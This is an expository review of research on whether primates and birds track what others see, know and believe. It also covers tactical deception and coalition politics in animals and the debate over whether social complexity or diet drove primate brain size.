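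Proximity will affect even a cunning animal's coalitions, because the animal has to act from where it is. Hemelrijk and Puga-Gonzalez therefore ask fieldworkers to record the positions of all the animals as well as their fights. The most informative cases would be those in which a monkey seeks support from another animal instead of a close, high-ranking and friendly bystander because that bystander is a friend of its opponent.

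## Do primates understand what others see, know and believe?

A baboon can learn which of two others ranks higher by watching them, but it would have to infer what they see or believe. In their 1978 article *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, which gave this ability its name, David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether apes make such inferences. They showed a chimpanzee called Sarah films of a person with a problem, such as bananas out of reach, and she usually picked the photograph that showed the solution. She may have understood what the person wanted, or just picked the picture that went best with the scene. *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes* (Tauzin, 2025) recounts Daniel Dennett's reply that such a test has to be new to the animal. In a familiar situation, the animal may just repeat what has earned it a reward before.

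Researchers have since tested three abilities separately. Suppose a dominant chimpanzee watches a keeper put a banana behind a rock. A subordinate that tracks seeing can tell whether the dominant can see the banana at that moment. If it tracks knowing, it also remembers that he was watching, and treats the banana as risky even after he turns away. If the keeper then moves the banana behind a tree while the dominant is elsewhere, a subordinate that tracks false beliefs will expect him to search behind the rock when he returns.

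### Begging and competing for food

Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy published the best-known negative results in 1996, from a series of experiments with young chimpanzees. In each test, a chimpanzee could beg by reaching out to either of two people, only one of whom could see it. The chimpanzees begged from someone facing them rather than someone with her back turned. But they did not reliably prefer a person holding a bucket beside her head to one with a bucket over it, or a person with a blindfold over her mouth to one with a blindfold over her eyes. A rule such as "beg from someone who is facing you" would produce all these results.

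Brian Hare, Josep Call, Bryan Agnetta and Michael Tomasello thought the task might be the problem. Chimpanzees seldom meet anyone who wants to give them food, but they often have to keep it from one another. In the team's experiments, published in 2000, a low-ranking chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for two pieces of food. The subordinate could see both pieces, but a barrier hid one from the dominant. Subordinates went for the hidden piece more often. They did so even when they had a small head start and had to choose before the dominant came in, so they were not just avoiding the piece the dominant was heading for.

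In 2001, Hare, Call and Tomasello tested whether chimpanzees understand what others know. A subordinate competed with a dominant for food that the dominant could not see, but in some trials the dominant had watched people hide the food. Subordinates went for the food more often if the dominant had not watched. They also did so if the experimenters replaced a dominant that had watched with one that had not, which suggests that they remembered who had seen what.

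Monkeys may also understand what others see and know. Jonathan Flombaum and Laurie Santos found that rhesus monkeys prefer to steal food from a person who can't see it, and Santos's group later concluded that monkeys track what others know.

### The behaviour-rule objection

Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk objected in 2003 that such choices can't show that an animal thinks about seeing. An animal can only work out what a dominant sees from cues, such as his head pointing towards the food with nothing in between. It might infer from these cues that he sees the food, and therefore that he will take it. But it might instead have learned that dominants take food their heads have pointed at, and predict that he will take it without thinking about what he sees. The animal would make the same choice either way, so researchers can't tell from the choice whether it inferred that he sees the food.

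The 2001 experiment would require a longer rule, which is to avoid food if this particular dominant was facing it when people hid it. Whiten and Byrne's argument about simplicity counts against a growing list of such rules, but a chimpanzee that has lived among others for many years could have learned quite a few.

Cecilia Heyes had proposed a more decisive test in 1998, which *An avian perspective on simulating other minds* describes. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles of different colours and finds that one pair is transparent and the other opaque. It then meets others wearing the goggles. Their behaviour doesn't reveal which of them can see, so the chimpanzee has to rely on its own experience of wearing the goggles. Gordon Gallup's suggestion about a baboon and a blindfolded rival used the same principle.

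*Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019) reports that chimpanzees have both failed and passed tests of whether they use their own experience to judge what others can see. When people wore visors or masks, the chimpanzees did not prefer to beg from the person whose visor they knew to be see-through. They did better when they could steal food from a competitor, choosing to reach from behind a screen they knew to be opaque rather than an identical-looking one they had previously seen through. The contrast supports the idea that competition gives chimpanzees a reason to use an ability they don't use when begging, which makes the begging results weak evidence that they lack it.

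### Expecting someone to be wrong

A chimpanzee could pass all these tests without understanding that anyone can be mistaken. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes the classic test of that understanding. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes away, and another doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. The experimenter asks a child where Sally will think the marble is, and the right answer is the basket. Children typically pass at about four, but much younger children seem to pass versions that record only where they look.

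For years apes failed every version of the test. Most versions involved competing for food, which may have made it harder for the apes to stop and choose well, as Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Eye tracking uncovered great apes' ability to anticipate*. The team therefore recorded eye movements. Apes soon lost interest in films made for infants, so the researchers made their own, in which a man fights with a person in a King Kong costume. One bonobo had stopped drinking her juice to watch an earlier film in this style.

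Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, showed two such stories to a total of 41 bonobos, chimpanzees and orangutans. In the first, Kong hits the man and hides in one of two haystacks while the man watches. The man goes through a door to fetch a stick, and while he is gone, Kong runs away. The man comes back and walks towards the midpoint between the haystacks. In the second story, Kong hides the man's stone in one of two boxes, then takes it away while the man is gone. The man returns and reaches between the boxes. In both stories, the researchers recorded which hiding place the ape looked at first while the man was still approaching or reaching.

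Each story had two versions. In one, the man saw Kong or the stone move from the first hiding place to the second before he left. In the other, the move happened after he left. The man should search the second place if he saw the move and the first place if he didn't, so an ape that always looked at the last hiding place used would fail one version. The researchers also asked 12 people to guess from the man's final movements alone where he was heading, and their guesses were no better than chance.

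In the haystack story, 20 apes looked first at the place where the man should mistakenly search, and 10 looked first at the other place. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. In the box story the split was 17 to 5, which chance would produce less than one time in fifty. When the team repeated the haystack story with the same apes, the split was 19 to 12, which was not significant by itself, but the two haystack rounds combined gave a significant result.

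Heyes offered an explanation that doesn't require the apes to understand people. The man wore a bright green shirt, and the apes may have associated it with the box that held the stone when the shirt was last in view. Seeing the shirt again would remind them of that box. She calls such general effects of memory and attention "submentalizing" and suggested testing for them by replacing the actors with objects.

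Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2017) did this in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis*, using a green semicircle for the man and a grey triangle for Kong. Only 22 of 43 apes looked at either box, compared with 22 of 30 in the original. They split 14 to 8, which is not significantly different from chance, but it is only three apes away from the original split of 17 to 5. Looking times are better evidence against Heyes. In the box story, apes looked clearly longer at the box where the man should search, while with the shapes they looked at both boxes for almost the same time.

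### Helping a mistaken person

*Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) tested whether 34 apes would act on what someone believes, rather than just look at a box. The apes first learned to unlock two boxes. An experimenter then put an object in one box and left, and an assistant moved it to the other and locked both. The experimenter came back, tried and failed to open the first box, which was now empty, and pushed both boxes towards the ape. An ape that understands that he wrongly believes the object is still in the first box should open the other one, because he wants the object. Other apes saw the same events, except that the experimenter came back in time to watch the transfer. He then knew the first box was empty, so when he tried to open it, he presumably wanted it open for some other reason.

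Apes opened the box containing the object in 76.5 per cent of trials if their experimenter was mistaken about where it was, and in 53.1 per cent if their experimenter knew. They got a grape whichever box they opened, so they could not have learned from the rewards which box to open.

In a second study with 29 of the apes, some saw an experimenter who didn't know where the object was, because the assistant was still holding it when the experimenter left. Those apes opened the box with the object 50.1 per cent of the time, compared with 72.0 per cent for apes that saw an experimenter who was mistaken about where it was. Reasoning that the experimenter didn't know where the object was, and so must be looking for it, can't explain this difference.

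The results are weakest when the experimenter watched the transfer. The apes should then have preferred the empty box, but they chose at random. Buttelmann and colleagues suggest that apes find it hard to see why anyone would want to open an empty box. Every result would also fit a simple rule that a person who pulls at the box where he last saw his object wants the object. When he last saw it in the other box or in someone's hands, the rule doesn't apply and the apes guess. The assistant also glanced furtively at the door only while moving the object without the experimenter seeing, which might have made the object seem more important.

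### A barrier that only some apes have seen through

The same rule, that people search for things where they last saw them, also explains how apes responded to the King Kong films. Kano and colleagues designed their 2019 experiment to exclude this explanation by combining the film about the boxes with Heyes's goggles test.

The researchers used two barriers covered in white cloth. They looked the same from a distance, but up close an ape could see through one of them. The other was opaque. Each of the 47 apes spent about five minutes watching an experimenter move food and other objects behind one barrier, the opaque one for 23 apes and the see-through one for 24. The next day, after a brief reminder, all of them watched the same film. The man saw Kong put the object in one box, then hurried behind a white barrier with his legs still visible. Kong moved the object to the other box and then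 took it away. The man came out and reached between the boxes for six seconds.

If the apes used a rule based only on the man's behaviour, both groups should look in the same places, because he behaved the same way for both. But an ape that thinks he couldn't see through the barrier should expect him to go to the first box, while an ape that thinks he watched everything has no reason to expect him at either box.

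Kano and colleagues gave each ape a score of (*T* − *D*) / (*T* + *D*), where *T* is the time it looked at the first box and *D* the time it looked at the other. The score is 1 if the ape looked only at the first box, −1 if only at the other and 0 if it divided its time equally. Thirteen apes in the opaque group and 17 in the see-through group looked at either box. The opaque group favoured the first box (p = 0.019), the see-through group had no significant preference, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.033).

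The first looks give a less encouraging picture. The table shows them for all the experiments with these films.

| Film | Looked first where the man should search | Looked first at the other place | Looked at neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haystacks | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Haystacks, repeated with the same apes | 19 | 12 | 9 |
| Boxes | 17 | 5 | 8 |
| Boxes, with shapes instead of actors | 14 | 8 | 21 |
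| Barrier, apes that knew it as opaque | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| Barrier, apes that knew it as see-through | 6 | 11 | 7 |

For the shapes and the see-through barrier, where no one is mistaken, the first column counts looks at the box where a mistaken person would search.

The first look was the main measure in 2016, and in the barrier experiment it did not differ between the two groups. Kano and colleagues reply that looking time has given more consistent results in studies of humans too, and that a six-second window gives an ape more time to form an expectation. Their explanation is reasonable, but the result appeared in only one of two measures, in a study of 30 animals, and needs to be repeated.

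Another reason for caution is that the infant experiments on which the films are based have only partly replicated. With both infants and adults, researchers mostly reproduced the result when the person they watched saw the object move, but not when it moved in that person's absence, as in the barrier film. Adults understand false beliefs, so the method can evidently miss an ability that is there. But a method this sensitive to details is also a poor basis for a firm conclusion about apes.

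If the barrier result holds, it refutes the original rule. But Kano and colleagues describe a modified form of the philosophical objection that could still hold. An ape may have learned that the barrier blocks a line of sight, and may expect people to search in the last place to which they had a clear line. This is the physical notion of looking that Jonathan Bennett thought many animals could have. Even then, the ape would be applying something it learned from its own view to another individual, which is as useful to a deceiver as knowing what seeing is like.

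### Something less than belief

An ape might expect a person to search in the wrong place without having an adult human's concept of belief. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed that humans have two systems for tracking other people's mental states. One is flexible but takes effort, while the other is fast but records only which objects have been in someone's view and where that person last encountered each of them. An ape with only the fast system could pass every test described so far.

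An explanation based on a record of where someone last met each individual should fail when the mistake is about what something is rather than where it is. Suppose the man doesn't know that Kong is his keeper in a costume. He will look for the keeper somewhere else while Kong is standing in front of him. The record can't explain that, because he has met the same individual twice without realising it. Kano and colleagues name mistakes about identity as the next thing to test in apes.

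Daniel Horschler, Evan MacLean and Laurie Santos have questioned whether primates represent beliefs even in the minimal sense. They propose that primates instead track awareness, a relation between an individual and a fact. If a dominant is aware that there is food behind the rock, the subordinate expects him to go there. If he isn't aware of it, the subordinate has no expectation about him. The subordinate does not represent him as ignorant or mistaken, which would require keeping his view of the world separate from its own.

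Awareness is enough to explain Hare's experiments, since the subordinate only has to avoid food that the dominant is aware of. It also fits how monkeys responded to a test made for infants. They looked longer when an informed person searched in the wrong place, as though this surprised them. When the person had a false belief, they looked equally long wherever she searched.

The ape results are harder to reconcile with this account. In the false-belief films, apes looked towards a particular wrong place, and in the helping task they worked out what a mistaken person wanted. An animal that only tracks awareness should have performed at chance in both. The account could still hold for apes if those results reflect chance or some simpler process, so the disagreement is largely about how convincing a few modest effects are. For monkeys, awareness is the better explanation at present.

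### Pointing for an ignorant partner

*Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025) directly tests whether apes represent others' ignorance. Three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco, each sat opposite a partner with three upturned cups between them. A second person hid food under one cup while the bonobo watched. If the partner found the food, the bonobo got it. In the practice trials, the partner always saw where the food went and revealed it without help.

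In the test trials, a screen stood between the partner and the cups while the second person hid the food. In half of these trials the screen had a window, so the partner could see where the food went. The partner then waited ten seconds, looked over the cups and wondered aloud where the food was. Each bonobo had 24 trials with an informed partner and 24 with an ignorant one. The bonobos pointed sooner and more often for the ignorant partner. The odds of pointing for an informed partner were 0.29 times the odds for an ignorant one (95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.67). Nyota, the only bonobo given a further test, also pointed more for an ignorant partner than when nobody was there.

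The study tested only three bonobos. Catherine Crockford, whose team had found that wild chimpanzees give more warning calls about a snake when their companions don't know about it, told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three bonobos showed the effect. She called the study valuable but wanted to see it done with more animals.

Two published replies question what the bonobos understood. In *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, Royka and Santos (2025) imagine a prisoner chained in a dungeon, with the key outside the window. When a stranger walks past, the prisoner has no idea what the stranger knows, but bangs on the window and points at the key because it might help. A bonobo could likewise point whenever it has no particular expectation about its partner, and stop when it recognises that the partner is aware of the food.

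Townrow and Krupenye had argued against a similar explanation, that bonobos point by default and hold back when their partner is informed. They noted that the bonobos rarely pointed in the practice trials. But the partner was informed in all of those trials, so both explanations predict little pointing in them.

Royka and Santos propose tests that could tell them apart. An ape that represents ignorance should expect an ignorant person to look for information, and should be surprised if that person finds food on the first try when there are 50 places to look.

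Tauzin thinks the bonobos may simply have learned how to get food. In the practice trials they got food without pointing, and the trials with an informed partner looked almost the same. When the partner was ignorant and the bonobo did not point, it got the food only about one time in three. Townrow and Krupenye report no sign that the bonobos learned during the experiment, though they could have learned from years of living with people that pointing works. In earlier work by Tauzin's team, with more apes and no practice trials, the apes could adjust how they pointed but did not do so to inform an ignorant partner. The bonobos clearly responded to whether the partner had been able to see the food being hidden, but it is less clear that they thought of him as not knowing where it was.

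### Ravens and scrub-jays

Some birds, though only very distantly related to primates, also seem to keep track of who has seen what. Ravens and scrub-jays cache food, hiding it to eat later, and steal from each other's caches. The arguments about their behaviour closely resemble those about apes.

Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, tested ravens in a room with a window into a second room. When the window was open and another raven was watching, the ravens finished their caches faster and went back less often to improve them than when the window was covered. They could hear the other raven in both cases. Each bird then learned to look through a peephole in the cover and watch a person hide food.

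In the crucial trials, the window was covered, one peephole was open and a loudspeaker played raven sounds. No other raven was present, so the birds couldn't have been reacting to another raven's head or eyes. They still cached as though a raven were watching them. They heard the same kind of sounds when the window was covered and no peephole was open, so the sounds can't explain why they cached differently when one was open. The ravens could have been following a rule about open holes and nearby ravens, but they would have had to build it from their own experience of looking through the hole. The apes may have taken the same step with the white barrier.

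Scrub-jays that have cached food in front of another bird often move it later, when they are alone. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* reports that only jays that had stolen food did this, which suggests that they draw on their own experience as thieves. Derek Penn and Povinelli think the jays have just learned to move food if another bird was watching. *After 150 years of watching* points out that both accounts rely on learning from the same kind of experience, so evidence that the jays learned does not show which account is right.

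Charlotte Hemelrijk, who co-created GrooFiWorld, helped build a simulation that explains re-caching differently. In *Corvid Re-Caching without 'Theory of Mind'* (van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk, 2012), a simulated jay has no plan to protect particular caches. A dominant onlooker stresses the jay, which then makes mistakes remembering where it put its food. When it later fails to find a cache, it reacts as if a thief had taken it, which causes more stress. Stress makes it want to cache more, so it moves food. These few assumptions reproduce many patterns that would otherwise each need their own rule.

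Like GrooFiWorld, the simulation can't show how real animals work, but in this case researchers tested the proposed mechanism. *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress* used real thefts to cause the stress the model requires, and concluded that stress did not explain the behaviour. The ravens' behaviour would also be hard to explain with the model, because it's unclear why an open peephole would stress a bird that doesn't connect it with being seen.

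### What a deceiver could do without each ability

An animal that couldn't track what others see, even as a line of sight, could still hide by keeping its distance from a dominant, as the macaques did during mating, or by staying silent, as the geladas did. It could also give false alarm calls, since the caller only needs listeners to react. But Luit could not have known when it was safe to turn round and face Nikkie, and Yeroen could not have limped only when Nikkie could see him, unless each had learned a suitable rule for every position. Subordinates would lose the hidden food in Hare's experiments. Recruiting an ally would also be harder, because a silent signal such as a capuchin's headflag works only if the ally is looking.

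An animal that couldn't track what others know would have trouble with deception that depends on what they have already seen. Plooij's chimpanzee shut the banana box when another appeared, which makes sense only if the newcomer hadn't already seen it open. An animal that tracked only what others see at the moment would shut the box even if the newcomer had. The young baboon who screamed for help also benefited because the helper hadn't watched the supposed attack, but the rule "scream when he is out of sight" would have been enough for that. In coalition politics, tracking what others know would matter most to a male who dealt with two rivals in secret. Kalunde had no secret to keep when he deserted Nsaba in the middle of their joint attack on Ntologi, because he did it in front of both males.

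Few, if any, observed acts clearly required an understanding of false belief. Figan only needed to expect that the other chimpanzees would follow him and that he could slip back alone. The chimpanzee that hid behind a tree also only needed to predict behaviour. A deceiver would need to understand false belief to predict which wrong place a rival would search, or to adjust its deception after the rival had discovered part of the truth. An ally would also need this understanding to plan a coup that exploited the alpha's mistaken trust in him, but there is no clear example of this from Arnhem or Mahale.

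## Do deception and coalition politics require a large brain?

Most of the deception and alliance-building recorded in primates could be done with quick learning and a good memory for individuals, without any understanding of false belief. But learning and memory need brain tissue, which takes a lot of energy to grow and run. If social manoeuvring needs a lot of that tissue, the species that manoeuvre most should have larger brains, or at least more tissue in the regions involved. Since about 1990, researchers have compared species to test this prediction.

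### The neocortex and the size of the group

Monkeys and apes have large brains mainly because their neocortex grew. Researchers often measure this growth with the neocortex ratio, the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. The human neocortex makes up about four-fifths of the brain, so the human ratio is about 4.

In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar reported that primates with a higher ratio live in larger groups. If *N* is the typical group size and *R* the neocortex ratio, his equation is

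log₁₀ *N* = 0.093 + 3.389 log₁₀ *R*

Doubling the ratio therefore multiplies the expected group size by about ten. For a human ratio of 4.1, the equation gives 148, the source of the popular claim that a person can maintain about 150 stable relationships.

Dunbar's explanation is known as the social brain hypothesis. *Social Brain Hypothesis*, a 2016 paper on wild chimpanzees, describes it as the idea that an animal's capacity to process information about relationships limits how large a group can be and still hold together. The amount of information can grow much faster than the group. A monkey in a group of 10 has nine relationships of its own, and there are 36 among the others. In a group of 50, it has 49 of its own, and there are 1,176 among the others. A monkey with triadic awareness would have some use for information about all these relationships.

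But time may also limit group size. Primates maintain their bonds largely by grooming, which can take up to a fifth of the day, and they groom more in larger groups.

Group size is also a poor measure of politics, since animals in a large group may only feed together. Lefebvre (2012), in *Primate encephalization*, reviewed 26 large comparative studies and found that neocortex size also correlates with the size of grooming cliques and the frequency of coalitions, which are more direct measures of politics. In one of the studies, high-ranking males monopolised mating less in species with a higher neocortex ratio. Low-ranking males in those species may use allies and concealment to get round their superiors. Alternatively, selection may favour muscle and long canines over brains in species where males win mates by fighting.

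Other results fit the political explanation poorly. One study in the review found that monogamous primates have larger brains than those in which one male mates with several females. If rivalry between males had driven brain growth, we would expect the reverse.

### Do larger-brained primates deceive more?

Deception is a more direct measure of social skill than group size or mating system, which describe how animals live. Whiten and Byrne had collected records of deception from fieldworkers, covering all the main branches of the primates. Byrne and Corp (2004), in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates*, used the enlarged catalogue of these records to compare each species' rate of deception with its brain size.

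Like Byrne and Whiten before them, Byrne and Corp controlled for how much observers had studied each species. Zimmer (2004), in *Machiavellian Monkeys*, gives the number of species as 18. According to New Scientist's *Sneakiest primates have biggest brains* (2004), bush babies and lemurs were among the least deceptive, and macaques and great apes among the most.

Species with a larger neocortex deceived significantly more often. The size of the rest of the brain made no significant difference, so the result does not merely reflect large animals having large brains. Group size made no significant difference either, which counts against the idea that animals in large groups deceive more only because they have more chances to.

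Byrne and Corp attribute deception to rapid learning and extensive social knowledge, and suggest that neocortex size limits how well an animal can learn in social situations. They do not conclude that a large neocortex lets a monkey infer what others are thinking. Byrne told New Scientist that a measure of cooperative skill would probably have given a similar result.

Byrne also explains most of the individual records by rapid learning. On this account, the extra brain tissue makes primates better at learning behaviour rules, but they still rely on those rules.

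Controlling for effort can't correct for observers who are readier to see cunning in an ape than in a lemur, so the correlation has the same weakness as the earlier counts. With only 18 species, a few that are well known for deception can also strongly affect the result.

### A cheat among cooperators

A species may also deceive often because it has a lot to gain from deception. Luke McNally and Andrew Jackson argued this in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*. An animal that helps only those who help in return will refuse to help a known cheat, so a cheat benefits from hiding its cheating.

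The model uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two individuals does best by refusing to help, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both helped. Pairs meet repeatedly in a very large population. Each individual follows one of three strategies. A conditional cooperator tries to help only other cooperators. An honest defector never helps and doesn't hide it. A tactical deceiver never helps either but hides it, for instance by cheating only when nobody is looking.

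The model has five quantities:

- *b* is the benefit of being helped.
- *c* is the cost of helping.
- *d* is the cost of the disguise.
- *s* is how often a conditional cooperator helps a defector by mistake.
- *q* is the chance that the disguise works.

A cooperator helps a deceiver if the disguise works, which happens with probability *q*. If the disguise fails, the cooperator still helps by mistake with probability *s*. The overall probability that the cooperator helps is therefore *q* + (1 − *q*)*s*, or *q* + *s* − *qs*.

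Let *x*, *y* and *z* be the shares of cooperators, deceivers and honest defectors in the population. Their average payoffs per round are

- conditional cooperator: (*b* − *c*)*x* − *c*(*q* + *s* − *qs*)*y* − *csz*
- tactical deceiver: *b*(*q* + *s* − *qs*)*x* − *d*
- honest defector: *bsx*

A cooperator gains from other cooperators and loses a little to each kind of cheat. Both kinds of cheat gain only from cooperators, and one kind, the deceiver, loses something by disguising itself.

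Suppose that everyone is a cooperator, so that *x* = 1, and a single deceiver appears. It does better than the cooperators, and its strategy spreads, if

*b*(*q* + *s* − *qs*) − *d* > *b* − *c*

McNally and Jackson illustrate the model with *b* = 1.5, *c* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.2. Suppose also that *d* = 0.1. Each cooperator then earns 1, and deceivers can invade only if their disguise works more than two-thirds of the time. If it works 80 per cent of the time, a deceiver gets help in 84 per cent of its encounters and earns 1.16. If it works half the time, the deceiver gets help in 60 per cent of encounters and earns 0.8. An honest defector earns only 0.3, so it can't invade.

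Deceivers that invade successfully do not last. Once they have displaced the cooperators, they have nobody to exploit, but their disguises still lower their payoff to −0.1. Honest defectors, with a payoff of 0, then replace them, leaving the population with neither cooperation nor deception.

For deceivers and cooperators to coexist, deception has to work less well as it becomes more common, as it would if cooperators learned to spot it. McNally and Jackson use the simplest assumption, *q* = 1 − *y*, so the disguise almost always works when it is very rare and never works when it is universal. With the same numbers as before, the population settles at half cooperators and half deceivers. Both types earn 0.35, about a third of what everyone earned when there were no deceivers. An honest defector would earn only 0.15, so honest defection can't spread.

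The share of deceivers rises when disguise is less of a burden, or when helping is more of a burden relative to its benefit. If the share rises too far, too few cooperators remain for the gains from exploiting them to outweigh the burden of disguise, and honest defectors take over.

None of this requires the deceiver to know that it is deceiving. Natural selection favours any behaviour that hides cheating, whether it is planned or just a habit of cheating when alone. McNally and Jackson think deliberate deception is probably very rare outside humans.

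If each form of cooperation gives cheats something to exploit, species that cooperate in more ways should deceive more. McNally and Jackson tested this on 24 species: three prosimians (the group that includes lemurs and bush babies), 17 monkeys and four apes. They gave each species one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for others' young. They took their records of deception from Byrne and Whiten's catalogue and from cases published since. They controlled for the number of scientific papers on each species and for how closely the species are related.

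The table shows how much log(deception frequency + 1) rises with each additional cooperative behaviour and with each one-unit increase in a brain measure.

| Records used | Brain measure | Effect of cooperativeness | Effect of brain measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-ranging animals only | Neocortex ratio | 0.96 (p = 0.010) | 0.83 (p = 0.20) |
| All, including captive | Neocortex ratio | 0.72 (p = 0.005) | −0.04 (p = 0.93) |
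| Free-ranging animals only | Log of neocortex volume | 0.97 (p = 0.013) | 0.34 (p = 0.64) |
| All, including captive | Log of neocortex volume | 0.69 (p = 0.007) | 0.32 (p = 0.51) |

In every version of the analysis, cooperativeness predicted deception and neither brain measure did. Byrne and Corp may therefore have found a link between deception and neocortex size because species with a large neocortex also tend to cooperate in more ways.

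However, these results do not show that the neocortex is irrelevant. In the free-ranging data, the standard error for the neocortex ratio was 0.63, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 2.1. That range includes both no effect and an effect twice as large as that of cooperativeness. A larger neocortex might also allow a species to cooperate in more ways, in which case controlling for cooperation would hide part of the neocortex's influence.

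The data on both deception and cooperation are weak. McNally and Jackson point out that nearly all the deception records are anecdotes, and that scoring cooperation as present or absent is crude. A species seen forming a coalition once gets the same score as one that does so every day. Researchers who study a species for its politics will probably notice both its coalitions and its deception, and adjusting for the number of papers on each species only partly corrects for this. McNally and Jackson call their analysis initial support rather than an authoritative test.

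### Fruit or company?

A long-standing alternative to the social explanation is that primates evolved large brains to find food. Fruit is scattered and ripens at different times, so an animal that lives on it has more to remember than one that lives on leaves. DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, tested the two explanations on a much larger sample of primates than earlier studies had used. After accounting for body size and ancestry, they found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, while several measures of social life did not predict brain size. In the same year, Lauren Powell and colleagues similarly found that ecology predicted brain size more strongly and consistently than social life did.

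Fruit-eating might be linked to large brains even if the demands of finding fruit did not drive brain growth. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and fruit supplies more calories than leaves. In setting out the competing hypotheses, *Whatever you want* (2019) notes that a species whose brain grew for social reasons might have needed a richer diet to feed it. In the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017), DeCasien also suggests that foraging, social structure and cognition probably evolved together.

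Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. DeCasien and colleagues studied the size of the whole brain relative to the body, while Byrne and Corp studied the neocortex. Lefebvre describes an analysis in which the result depended on this choice. When the researchers used whole-brain size corrected for body size, the area over which a species ranges was the only significant predictor, and group size and fruit in the diet were not significant. When they used neocortex ratios, calculated in five ways, group size was the only significant predictor.

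Lefebvre counted 14 ways of correcting neocortex size in the literature. Across 43 species, one common measure of relative neocortex size had almost no relationship with another. A researcher who tries several measures and reports only the one that gives the desired result could support either answer. The subtitle of *Whatever you want* calls inconsistent results in this field "the rule, not the exception".

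Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, combined 44 published analyses and found some patterns in their conflicting results. Social life, cooperation and cognition were consistently associated with absolute brain size, neocortex volume and neocortex ratio. Diet was consistently associated with brain size relative to the body. In a further analysis, neocortex size predicted group size, while the size of the rest of the brain predicted ecological traits.

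This would explain how both camps could be right. But Dunbar is the main author of the social brain hypothesis. The synthesis also combines p-values from published work, which can exaggerate an effect if studies that found no effect went unpublished. Shultz and Dunbar acknowledge that they can't correct for this. They also reject the diet data that DeCasien and colleagues used because they consider it inconsistent with other published sources.

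Other recent analyses also allow for both diet and sociality as causes. *Why big brains?* (2021) found that diet appeared in all of its best-fitting models for primates, but that two measures of sociality were also associated with whole-brain size. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) state their conclusion in their title, *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, now assigns the two causes different roles. In this account, brains grew because species relied on large groups for protection against predators, but they could grow significantly only if the species ate more fruit, which would have supplied the energy.

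If political skill depends on brain size, larger-brained individuals might also do better than others of their species. *Endocranial volume is variable and heritable, but not related to fitness* (2021) found no such advantage in a free-ranging primate population. This is only mild evidence against a link between brain size and political skill, because the costs of a larger brain may cancel its benefits, and brain size varies much less within a species than between species.

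Outside the primates, the link between social living and brain size is inconsistent. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* (2012) found that social carnivores do not have larger brains overall, but they do have a relatively larger cerebrum, the part that contains the neocortex. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (2025) supports the hypothesis with within-species comparisons of wild fish. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) provides evidence against it in octopuses, squid and their relatives.

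As *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (2017) emphasises, virtually all of this evidence is correlational. It also concerns why some brains became larger, not how large a brain deception and coalitions require. A brain that became larger because finding fruit was difficult could still be used to outwit rivals, and a small brain might be enough for that too. To find out how small a brain is enough, we have to look for similar behaviour in animals with smaller or very different brains.

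### Hyena coalitions

Spotted hyenas are only distantly related to primates, but their society is much like that of baboons. They live in clans with a stable hierarchy, and young hyenas acquire a rank just below their mother's, largely because she and her allies support them in fights.

Hyena coalitions are also like those of monkeys. Anne Engh, Kay Holekamp and colleagues reported in 2005 that a hyena that joins a fight usually supports the higher-ranking side. This alone is little evidence of what the hyena knows, since the simulated monkeys in GrooFiWorld did the same by attacking only those they expected to beat. But after a fight, hyenas were also more likely to attack their opponent's relatives than to attack other low-ranking animals. To do this, a hyena must know which animals belong together, even if it has no concept of kinship.

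Coalitions can also change a hyena's rank. In 2019, Eli Strauss and Holekamp used decades of records from Kenya and found that the few hyenas that rose above the rank they were born to tended to be those that repeatedly formed coalitions with their closest allies. Hyenas have ranks, alliances and some knowledge of third parties, and they occasionally rise in rank. Neither study documents bargaining like Yeroen's at Arnhem.

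### Ravens that break up friendships

Ravens come closer to such manoeuvres. Young ravens live in loose flocks, and those that form a close bond with a partner rise in rank. In 2014, Jorg Massen, Thomas Bugnyar and colleagues reported that wild ravens in the Austrian Alps sometimes interrupt two others preening each other, by attacking one of them or pushing in between. Ravens that already had a bond did this most, mainly to birds that were still forming one. They risked a fight and gained nothing obvious at the time. The researchers suggested that interrupting a bond early stops a rival alliance from forming.

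Luit and Nikkie did something similar when each tried to keep the other away from Yeroen. But a raven could act against future rivals without foreseeing an alliance. It might simply be irritated when weaker birds preen nearby, and the irritation could have evolved because ravens that had it kept their rank. The observations can't rule out this explanation, though the birds' choice of target makes its simplest version unlikely.

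Massen and colleagues also played recorded calls to captive ravens. In some recordings, a lower-ranking bird seemed to dominate a higher-ranking one. The ravens responded differently to these reversals than to calls that fitted the usual order, much as baboons do. They noticed reversals even in a neighbouring group that they could see and hear but had never joined, so they could not have learned those ranks from their own fights.

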